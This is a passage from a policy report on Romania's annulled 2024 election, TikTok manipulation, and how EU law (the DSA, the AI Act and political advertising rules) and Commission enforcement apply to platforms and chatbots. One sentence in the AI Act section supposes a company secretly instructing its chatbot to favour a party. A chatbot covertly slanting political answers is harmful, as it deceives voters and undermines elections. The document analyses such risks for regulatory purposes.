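of his votes, or roughly one in six. That is about 350,000 people. (The number would be smaller if some of them would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu.) Studies of established candidates in the United States give little reason to expect an effect of this size, but Georgescu was almost unknown. Romanians also had many candidates to choose from, so a voter could switch to him without crossing a deep party divide.

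His support more than doubled between the last poll and the vote. Either many people decided in the final days or the polls had missed many of his supporters, and neither explanation shows what part the fake accounts played. VIGINUM itself says that a candidate's prominence online is not enough to explain why people voted for him.

### The criminal cases

Romanian prosecutors have brought several cases since the annulment, and the case against Peșchir is the most closely related to the TikTok campaign. They accuse him of 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, more than twice the sum in the intelligence files. In October 2026 they sent him to trial in Brașov, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Румынии судят спонсора пророссийского кандидата Джорджеску за подкуп избирателей*. Peșchir has said he simply likes tipping creators with his own money and admires Georgescu. A conviction would establish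 that some of the support was illegal, but it would not necessarily show that the money came from abroad.

The cases against Georgescu concern other matters. None of the six charges that prosecutors first brought against him, in February 2025, was about the TikTok campaign. He went on trial on 9 September 2026 with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports the central allegation, that the two men discussed a plan for people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent. The alleged discussion took place just after the annulment, so it could not justify the annulment even if the court finds that it happened.

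On 12 November 2026, prosecutors also indicted Georgescu over an alleged fraud. They say he ran a group that tricked a businessman into paying €1.1 million by promising help with a credit line (Reuters, *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential frontrunner on fraud charges*, 2026).

Prosecutors are also investigating the annulment. They opened a case in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The case is *in rem*, meaning it concerns the events and names no suspect, so it is not a finding that the judges did anything wrong.

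### The Commission's inquiry into TikTok

The European Commission acted quickly at first, sending TikTok a formal request for information on 29 November 2024, five days after the vote. On 5 December, the day before the annulment, it issued a retention order requiring the company to preserve data on election risks. On 17 December it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

The Commission's proceedings mainly examine whether TikTok did enough to protect its recommender system against coordinated or automated manipulation, and how it handled political advertising and paid political content, including content from influencers who got round its ban. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the languages and regional features of national elections. The company could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok replied that it does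 not accept paid political ads and proactively removes content that breaks its rules on misinformation, according to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*.

The Commission does not have to prove who organised the campaign to decide whether TikTok broke the law by leaving its system open to manipulation. The answer would be the same whether every organiser was Romanian or Russia directed all of them.

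The inquiry also leaves out much of the campaign. Albert notes that investigators found similar coordinated activity on Meta's platforms and signs of coordination through Google's ads. The DSA's strictest duties do not apply to Telegram, where organisers gave out clips and instructions.

Progress has been slow since then. In January 2026, the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still "collecting facts and data from all parties involved", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). One of them, Dan Barna, replied that Europe needed rapid responses, not findings after the fact. In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results. She said the matter could not remain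 a discussion between platforms and bureaucrats, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

On 8 October 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) adds that the inquiry may also use evidence from other European elections, which could strengthen the case but also prolong it. In November, Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*, a programme on Romanian public television, reported that the inquiry's result was still pending.

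Publishing TikTok's internal records would help researchers as well as politicians, because the records might show how many Romanians saw the coordinated comments before 24 November and whether those comments changed what TikTok recommended.

TikTok announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections and took steps to detect and label political accounts. Romania's telecoms regulator, ANCOM, which coordinates DSA enforcement there, ran a stress test with the platforms in March 2025. In the five weeks before the rerun, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* still found 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties.

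### The dispute over the annulment

Many Romanians think the court did more damage than the campaign. The annulment cancelled more than nine million votes, most of them for candidates whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. It also cancelled a runoff in which voters could have rejected Georgescu themselves. Lasconi, who would have faced him, condemned the decision at the time.

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, wrote in January 2025 that courts should not rely solely on classified intelligence to annul elections, and should specify the violations and the evidence. This criticism is hard to dismiss, because the court reversed its own validation within four days, relying on short intelligence summaries that nobody had tested in a hearing.

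AUR goes much further. In a November 2026 report, it argued that the accusation of Russian interference had served as a "common language" for several interests that wanted the vote cancelled, and pointed out that neither runoff candidate represented the government (Cristescu, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*, 2026). AUR MP Laura Gherasim accused the European Commission of helping to censor campaign messages (Mediafax, *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România*, 2026). AUR is not a neutral judge, since Simion lost the rerun. TikTok also says that the largest fake network mainly promoted AUR, although that does not show that the party ordered it.

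The court's defenders can reply that hidden funding and unlabelled advertising broke electoral law and gave one candidate an unfair advantage, whoever was responsible, so the court did not need to prove Russian involvement or count the votes that changed. Nor could it realistically have waited for proof, since Peșchir's case took almost two years to reach a court, and by then the winner would have been in office. Romanians also got a new election within six months, in which a candidate with similar views stood and lost.

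This reply is more convincing as a defence of the annulment than of Georgescu's exclusion. If the aim was to let voters choose again without manipulation, barring the man who had come first prevented his supporters from choosing him again. It also gave them reason to believe that the authorities objected to him rather than to the methods used to promote him. In November 2026, after a court moved Georgescu from jail to house arrest, Simion called him a former political prisoner.

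Earlier action might have avoided the dilemma, since labelling the influencers' videos or removing the fake accounts in mid-November would not have required anyone to cancel a vote. Two days after the first round, 21 Romanian civil society organisations criticised TikTok, ANCOM and the European Commission for failing to deal with the risks in time. *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (Lupu, 2026) reports that the Romanian authorities asked the Commission for help with social media only after that round, though ANCOM defends its approach.

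## What EU law requires of platforms and AI providers during elections

The Commission's inquiry into TikTok over the Romanian election concerns duties that the company already had before the vote under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The DSA applies to online services with a substantial connection to the EU, wherever the company is based. A service has such a connection if it has many users in a member state or targets that state, for example by advertising in its language. Being accessible from the EU is not enough. The AI Act and a regulation on political advertising add narrower rules.

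### The yearly cycle

The strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated under Article 33. A company has four months to comply after the Commission notifies it.

Article 34 requires the company to assess its systemic risks at least once a year. These are risks to society from a service's design or use, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The company has to examine how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and data practices affect each risk, and how people could manipulate the service with fake or automated accounts. It also has to consider the languages and regions of individual member states. Because the duty covers both design and use, it applies to a ranking change ordered by the owner as well as to a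 network of fake accounts.

A company must also assess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. A new ranking model released a month before an election could qualify, but the DSA does not define "critical impact", so the company initially decides whether it does. X changes its ranking weights so often that assessing every change separately would be impractical.

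Under Article 35, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, such as adjusting the recommender system or adding moderators. It chooses the measures itself and must consider their effect on fundamental rights, including free speech. The company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year (Article 37). If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

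Voters may not learn how a platform assessed the risks to an election until long after it took place. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a company must publish its risk assessment, its measures to reduce the risks and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. The first 19 designated services had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023, but most published them only in November 2024. The Commission can request the documents earlier.

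### What users and researchers can find out

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. They do not have to publish the exact weights, though X has done so.

Very large services must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains in a complaint about YouTube that such a feed must not select content through automated analysis of a user's behaviour. Article 38 lets companies make the profiled feed the default, but EDPB (2025), the EU's board of data protection authorities, recommends presenting the options equally and not nudging users towards profiling. The American experiment on X suggests that this choice may do little to change the opinions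 of people who already use the algorithmic feed.

Article 39 requires a searchable public database of advertisements, which must keep each one for a year after it last appeared. It must include the content, who paid, how the advertiser targeted the ad and how many people it reached. If a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the database gives the reason but leaves out the content, the sponsor and the payer. When a platform that bans political ads finds and removes a hidden one, researchers therefore cannot use the database to find out who paid for it.

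Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Paragraph 12 gives them access to data that is already public on the service, such as posts and view counts, in real time where technically possible. Paragraph 4 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data, which could include how many different people in a country saw a campaign's posts. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of Moldova's election alone would not qualify.

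Researchers can also go to court. After X refused a request for public data, Democracy Reporting International sued in Berlin. The court recognised researchers' right to the data and confirmed that they can bring such cases outside the country where a platform has its headquarters.

### From an information request to a fine

The table shows the Commission's main powers. It does not have to use all of them in every case.

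| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 67 | Demand documents and explanations. A misleading answer can cost up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Formal proceedings | 66 | Open a case against the company |
| Interim measures | 70 | Order temporary changes in urgent cases |
| Preliminary findings | 79 | Give its provisional view that the company broke the DSA, to which the company may reply |
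| Commitments | 71 | Make changes that the company has offered legally binding |
| Decision and fine | 73, 74 | Order the company to comply and fine it up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Periodic penalties | 76 | Charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |

The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. Interim measures are the step most likely to help during a campaign, but the Commission can order them only if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. It would rarely have much time to gather that evidence, since a candidate can gain support as quickly as Călin Georgescu did.

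Article 36 also allows the Commission to demand action in a crisis, defined as a serious threat to public security or public health. Election interference might qualify, but the Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it, and the company chooses the measures. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing a protocol to coordinate authorities during large cases of information manipulation.

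Only the Commission enforces the duties specific to very large services. It shares enforcement of their other duties, such as those in Article 27, with the digital services coordinator, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. The coordinator alone supervises smaller services. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in the EU, and the coordinator in the representative's country supervises it.

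Telegram, which Georgescu's organisers used, has reported fewer than 45 million EU users and named a representative in Belgium. If Romania's coordinator suspects a breach, it can ask the Belgian coordinator to act, but the Belgian coordinator has up to two months to respond. National authorities can also use their own laws to order a service to remove a particular illegal post, though many misleading posts about candidates are legal. Article 9 requires the service to report what it did in response to an order.

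### The 2024 election guidelines

Article 35 does not specify which measures a platform should take during an election. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that platforms have measures in place one to six months before the election period and keep them for at least a month afterwards. Under the guidelines, a platform should have a team that knows the country and its language, direct users to official voting information, label accounts that foreign states control, and let influencers declare paid political content. It should also reduce the prominence of election claims that fact-checkers have found false, and have outsiders test its recommender system for bias and vulnerability to manipulation.

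The recommendations on generative AI depend on whether people use a service to create AI material or to spread it. A service used to create it should be tested on election topics before release, monitored for accuracy, and designed to mark its output so that software can detect it. It should also cite sources where possible and base election information on reliable ones, such as electoral authorities. That would help a voter who asks how to register more than one who asks about a new rumour about a candidate, since electoral authorities rarely publish anything on such rumours. A service used to spread AI material should label realistic fakes, keep the labels when users share the material, and look for other companies' watermarks.

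The guidelines are not binding, so a platform can ignore them and still comply with Article 35 if its own measures are effective. However, the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* quotes the Commission as saying it can request information or open proceedings if it receives information that casts doubt on a company's measures. A company that takes a different approach should therefore have evidence that it works.

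### Preparing for a presidential election

Suppose a video platform has nine million users in a member state that will elect a president in November, and its staff want to avoid a repeat of the Romanian case. The table applies the factors in Article 34 to this election. Its questions and records are examples, not requirements of the DSA.

| Factor | What the platform would assess | What it could document |
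|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | Could thousands of comments naming a candidate spread videos about them? | Results of a simulated attack |
| Content moderation | Can enough staff read the language, including slang? | Staff numbers and response times |
| Terms and enforcement | Do influencers get around the ban on political ads? | Checks on a sample of popular videos |
| Advertising | Could a foreign sponsor buy ads through a local agency? | Identity checks and rejected ads |
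| Data practices | Does the system infer users' politics? | The data it uses, and tests without them |
| Manipulation | Would anyone notice if hundreds of dormant accounts became active? | Tests of how many such accounts staff detect |

Suppose the simulated attack shows that 5,000 coordinated comments double the number of strangers who see videos about a candidate. The platform could give less weight to comments from accounts with little history and test the change on a random sample of users. It should record whether the change weakens the attack and, because Article 35 requires it to consider free speech, whether real supporters' comments lose reach.

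After the vote, the guidelines recommend a review that includes both the average and the distribution of response times. If moderators deal with 90% of reported posts in two hours and the other 10% in five days, the average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 120 = 13.8 hours

That figure describes neither group. The slow cases might include the most popular posts, so the guidelines recommend also reporting how far the posts had spread.

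The platform must keep the supporting documents for its risk assessment for at least three years. It could cover several elections in one yearly assessment, because the DSA does not expressly require a separate one for each election. A snap election may then fall between two assessments. Germany's governing coalition collapsed less than four months before the February 2025 election, so six months of preparation was impossible.

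### How chatbots fit into the DSA

The DSA, which the EU adopted a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, has no category for chatbots. A chatbot's status under it depends on the service's other functions.

X has to include Grok in its risk assessment because Article 34 covers a platform's "related systems". According to Pingen, the Commission is examining whether X assessed its risks before it introduced Grok features that significantly affected those risks. That case concerns illegal content such as manipulated sexual images, but the duty also applies to Grok's political answers on X. It is less clear whether the duty covers Grok's separate app.

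ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA, which defines one as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings, including those on elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a newer figure of 159.1 million.

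Commentators disagree about whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine extends to its chat function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers the part that retrieves information, "not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the decision does not separate the two, and that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a related system. This could matter to a voter who asks which party to choose, because ChatGPT automatically determines whether to search the web. It did so for about 46% of queries, according to a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite.

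Lorente and Gardhouse would treat ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search, because answers from its training data meet the same need for information. But the DSA's definition refers to searches of websites, which ChatGPT does not perform in that case. The related-systems argument is easier to defend because it does not require a broader reading of the definition. If the same model writes the answer with or without a search, a political slant in the model could affect both kinds of answer.

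Users can also publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, for others to find and use. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT partly an online platform. On that view, a foreign campaign that published a supposedly neutral voting adviser as a custom GPT would be much like one that opened a fake social media account.

Designation gives researchers a right to data from OpenAI, but few ChatGPT conversations are public. Researchers would probably have to be vetted and request internal data to learn how often ChatGPT recommends each party. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. OpenAI will also have to maintain an advertising database because it is opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

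OpenAI's first risk assessment is due before France's presidential election in April 2027. If publication takes as long as it did for the first designated services, the public will not see the assessment until about April 2028.

A chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a platform may have no election duties under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite, argue that it is not a hosting service, because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the company stores prompts at users' request. Even if that makes the chatbot a hosting service, it has to assess risks to elections only if it is also a very large platform or search engine. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no online service to regulate.

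### The AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases because it regulates AI systems and models regardless of the type of service that offers them. It classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election result or how people vote. That would include a chatbot designed to persuade voters, but not software that plans a party's canvassing routes, because voters do not see its output. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

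General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for systems intended to influence elections. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a way to influence elections, even if its voting advice has that effect. The Act defines intention largely by the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a company that secretly told its chatbot to favour a party might escape the high-risk rules. A separate ban on manipulative AI could apply, but only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and it is unsettled whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

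Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic material so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Covert campaigns are unlikely to comply, so marking will help against them only if the marks are hard to remove and platforms check for them.

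Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, lists "harmful manipulation" among these risks. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. The code is therefore relevant to the experiments in which chatbots changed voters' minds, but it sets no standard of political balance. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the legal duty to assess systemic risks applies whether or not a developer signs.

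### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors and other messages designed to influence a vote. An ad must carry a label and information about its sponsor, its cost and any targeting. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting. The EU's most direct restriction on foreign money in online campaigns bars companies from selling political ads to most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

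Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both cited the difficulty of complying with the regulation. Their withdrawal closed this channel to foreign sponsors and also to new parties that had used ads to reach people who did not follow them. Those parties now depend more on unpaid posts, and therefore on recommender systems. Campaigns can also pay influencers, as they did in Romania. The regulation covers these payments, but voters benefit only if someone discloses or discovers them.

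Elon Musk's posts in support of the AfD are probably not political advertising, because the regulation exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply if his company gave those posts extra reach.

### No duty of political neutrality

None of these laws requires a feed or chatbot to treat parties equally. They also do not require companies to publish system prompts or remove false but legal claims, and they do not stop foreigners from openly supporting a candidate. The closest thing to a neutrality rule is a recommendation in the European Commission's election guidelines that platforms show that their moderation decisions do not affect the equality of candidates.

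A platform could favour a party by boosting its posts, without moderating anyone. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules has to give the author a reason, but one that boosts a rival's posts does not have to notify the people whose posts lose reach. Keeping a ranking multiplier for one party secret could breach Article 27 if the multiplier were a main parameter of the ranking. If the platform disclosed it, the Commission would have to rely mainly on Articles 34 and 35 and show that the platform had failed to assess or reduce a risk to the election.

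A neutrality rule would also have to define equal treatment. In the audit of X before the German election, the AfD's share of politicians' appearances in the test feeds was about 2.5 times its share of politicians' posts, but about 1.8 times its eventual vote share of 20.8%. A standard based on engagement might permit an even larger share, since AfD posts drew more likes and reposts on average. The DSA does not specify which standard applies, so a platform cannot know in advance how much political skew the Commission would accept.

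## How the EU has enforced the Digital Services Act

By early November 2026, the European Commission had made six final decisions under the Digital Services Act (DSA), none of them based on harm to an election. Three were fines, against X and the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. In the other three, the Commission accepted binding commitments, twice from TikTok and once from AliExpress, according to its public case log. Romania Insider reports that the Commission has told members of the European Parliament that its proceedings against X, Meta and TikTok also concern risks to elections and civic debate. The Commission has not decided those parts of the cases.

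### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Pingen lists three grounds for the fine. X broke Article 25(1), which bans deceptive design, because its blue checkmark suggested that X had verified an account, although anyone could buy the checkmark without a meaningful identity check. X's advertising database broke Article 39 because it lacked clear information on what ads contained and who had paid for them, and X had made it hard to use. X also broke Article 40(12) by failing to give researchers effective access to public data.

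The Commission did not have to judge X's ranking or any individual post to reach this decision. But all three breaches could help a covert campaign. The campaign's accounts could buy a badge that looked like proof of identity, and researchers had less information to help them find those accounts or their sponsors.

X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's action plan for its ad database and researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the database's search features and publish more about each ad. It will also give eligible researchers free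 access to public data and stop forbidding them from collecting it automatically from the site.

The national regulators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, had called X's plan insufficient because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an audit, so researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for the full improvements, more than three years after the Commission opened the case. X has also challenged the fine in court, with the US government's support.

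### Grok and X's recommender system

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a new case. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether it submitted a separate risk report before introducing functions with a critical impact. The document names illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's health as risks, but does not mention Grok's political answers.

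*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that X should have covered it either as part of its own service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, X's reports will also have to cover Grok's effect on elections.

On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 inquiry into X's recommender system. This inquiry is more directly relevant to owner steering. According to the announcement, which IT-Online reproduces, the inquiry now covers all the systemic risks defined in the DSA, including those from X's switch to a Grok-based recommender.

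On 17 January 2025, five weeks before Germany's election, the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of later changes. The outside audit of X before that election could not establish why its test feeds over-represented the AfD and the BSW. X's internal records, which the Commission may already have, might show whether anyone at the company had changed the ranking to help a party.

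As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's log listed no preliminary findings on Grok or the recommender system. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the Grok investigation as still undecided.

### TikTok's advertising and feed

On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a similar advertising case against TikTok without a fine. TikTok committed to showing each ad in its database exactly as users saw it, including any links, and to updating the database within 24 hours, quick enough for a journalist to examine an ad while a campaign is still under way. TikTok had up to 12 months to make the changes, so the last deadlines fall in December 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* notes that accepting commitments lets the Commission settle a case without formally finding that the company broke the law.

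The Commission then issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. On 6 February, it objected to features it considers addictive, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's description "categorically false and entirely meritless". ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the maximum fine of 6% of revenue could exceed $11 billion.

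The July findings concern minors with public accounts. TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through For You. The European Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos there.

On 6 November, the Commission challenged TikTok's For You feed over what it calls the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* argues that this can damage people's mental health if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok breached Articles 34 and 35 by failing to assess risks adequately or provide adequate safeguards. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to EU officials, regulators had never before directly challenged a major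 platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

### What the rabbit-hole case could mean for elections

The Commission could use much of the reasoning from its November findings in an election case, although the findings do not mention elections. In them, it objects to repeated exposure to videos, even where each video is legal and follows TikTok's rules. Most political videos are also legal, so a case about a skewed political feed would similarly have to focus on repeated exposure.

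The findings also concern how well TikTok studied its own system. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) identifies several gaps in the company's 2025 risk report. TikTok rated "online engagement risks" as one broad category, which included repetitive content, extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after. The report includes little about what the feed showed people after they watched a first video on a sensitive subject, or how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

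TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition is software that spaces out similar videos that break no rules, so removal figures cannot show whether it works. Election risk assessments could have the same weakness. For example, TikTok published how many fake accounts it had removed in Romania, but those numbers do not measure how much the accounts had affected its recommendations.

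The Commission can fine a platform for a poor risk assessment alone. It fined Temu €200 million largely because the company relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. In an election case, the Commission might likewise show that a platform had never tested whether coordinated comments could promote a candidate, and it would not have to prove that any votes had changed.

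The changes the Commission wants could affect politics directly, because the same feed ranks political videos. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. Viewing time had the strongest influence on recommendations in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues, so this change might reduce the reach of political videos that people watch but would rather not see. However, committed supporters may explicitly ask for more hostile videos, so the feed might not become less divisive.

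Harm to an election is also harder to define than harm to mental health. A platform can show someone fewer videos about sadness without taking a political side, but showing fewer videos about one party helps its rivals. Albert asks where the Commission can legally draw the line between adequate and inadequate protection of an election. The November findings are provisional and do not answer that question.

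### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, again under the duties to assess and reduce risks. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission estimates that millions of deceptive ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote investments. The Commission says Meta did not do enough about fake accounts that posted many such ads, often automatically, even though the problem had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

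Like covert political campaigns, the scammers use fake accounts and imitate well-known people, so some of the proposed remedies could help against both. If Meta verified its advertisers, for instance, a foreign sponsor would find it harder to hide behind a false name, though a local intermediary could still buy the ads.

The case began in April 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, and originally also concerned disinformation and Meta's practice of reducing the visibility of political content. The Commission's earlier findings against Meta came in October 2025, on researchers' access to data and the reporting of illegal content, and in April 2026, on children under 13. The Commission's log also lists findings dated 10 July 2026, without their subject. None of the other findings concerns political content or deceptive political campaigns.

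### How long the cases take

The table shows the number of months from the opening of each case to a final decision, or to 5 December 2026 if the case is still open.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, ads and data access | Dec 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, Dec 2025 | 24 |
| X: recommender system | Dec 2023, extended Jan 2026 | None | Open | 36 |
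| X: Grok | Jan 2026 | None | Open | 10 |
| TikTok: advertising database | Feb 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, Dec 2025 | 22 |
| TikTok: feed design and minors | Feb 2024 | Feb, July and Nov 2026 | Open | 34 |
| TikTok Lite | Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, Aug 2024 | 3 |
| TikTok: Romanian election | Dec 2024 | None | Open | 24 |
| Meta: scam ads | Apr 2024 | Dec 2026 | Open | 31 |
| Meta: children under 13 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | Open | 31 |
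| AliExpress: illegal products | Mar 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Temu: illegal products | Oct 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |

Călin Georgescu's rise in Romania took about four weeks. Germany's 2025 election took place less than four months after the governing coalition collapsed. Even the fastest fine under the Digital Services Act took more than five times as long as that.

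TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, is the exception. When the Commission opened that case, it also said it intended to impose interim measures, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. It made the withdrawal binding 15 weeks after the case began. So the Commission can get results during a campaign if the company gives way. But TikTok could switch off the rewards and leave the rest of its service unchanged, which would be much harder with a ranking system. The log lists no similar threat of interim measures in an election case.

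### Why the cases are slow

Some of the delay comes from the companies' rights of defence. After preliminary findings, a company may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the national regulators. The time from findings to fine was 10 months for Temu, 13 for AliExpress and 17 for X. At that pace, a final decision on TikTok's rabbit holes would come between September 2027 and April 2028. X's recommender case has gone three years without any findings, so the right to reply does not explain that delay.

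Evidence is probably a larger obstacle in cases about elections. For the February findings against TikTok, the European Commission analysed internal data, risk reports and scientific research, and interviewed experts in fields including behavioural addiction. For Temu, it could rely partly on a test in which investigators bought chargers and toys and checked whether they were safe. It is much harder to test a feed as it was during a past election, especially because X has since replaced its ranking system.

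Orders to preserve data reduce this problem. The Brussels Times' *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections* reports that the order to TikTok covers all national elections in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. That period includes the German election but not the Romanian rerun in May.

A shortage of staff may also slow the work. The Commission supervises 28 designated services and has open proceedings against at least ten of them. The DSA makes the companies pay for their own supervision, but caps each company's yearly fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. More staff could analyse documents faster, but could not shorten the time a company needs to reply.

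*Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to the law's complexity and partly to tensions with the United States during trade talks and the war in Ukraine. The Commission has since fined X and issued several sets of findings against Meta, so American objections have not stopped enforcement. They may have delayed it, but outsiders cannot easily tell political delay from legal caution because the Commission keeps its open investigations confidential.

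### Too weak, or censorship?

Romania Insider reports that Dan Barna and Vlad Voiculescu, the two Romanian members of the European Parliament who asked about the TikTok inquiry, call the Commission's slow reaction "a danger to democracy". Vergnolle doubts that the DSA can deal with disinformation if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences even over child abuse images, whose illegality is hardly in dispute.

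Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that the Commission has taken "swift and decisive action" and treats open cases as a priority (European Parliament, *Parliamentary question*, 2025). An open investigation can also change a company's behaviour. Virkkunen told Euronews (2025) that she welcomed the changes TikTok had made before Romania's election rerun.

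That is a partial answer, because the annulment brought TikTok so much bad publicity that it might have made those changes even without the investigation. Hundreds of accounts still impersonated candidates or parties before the rerun. Voluntary improvements also leave other platforms unsure of what the law requires.

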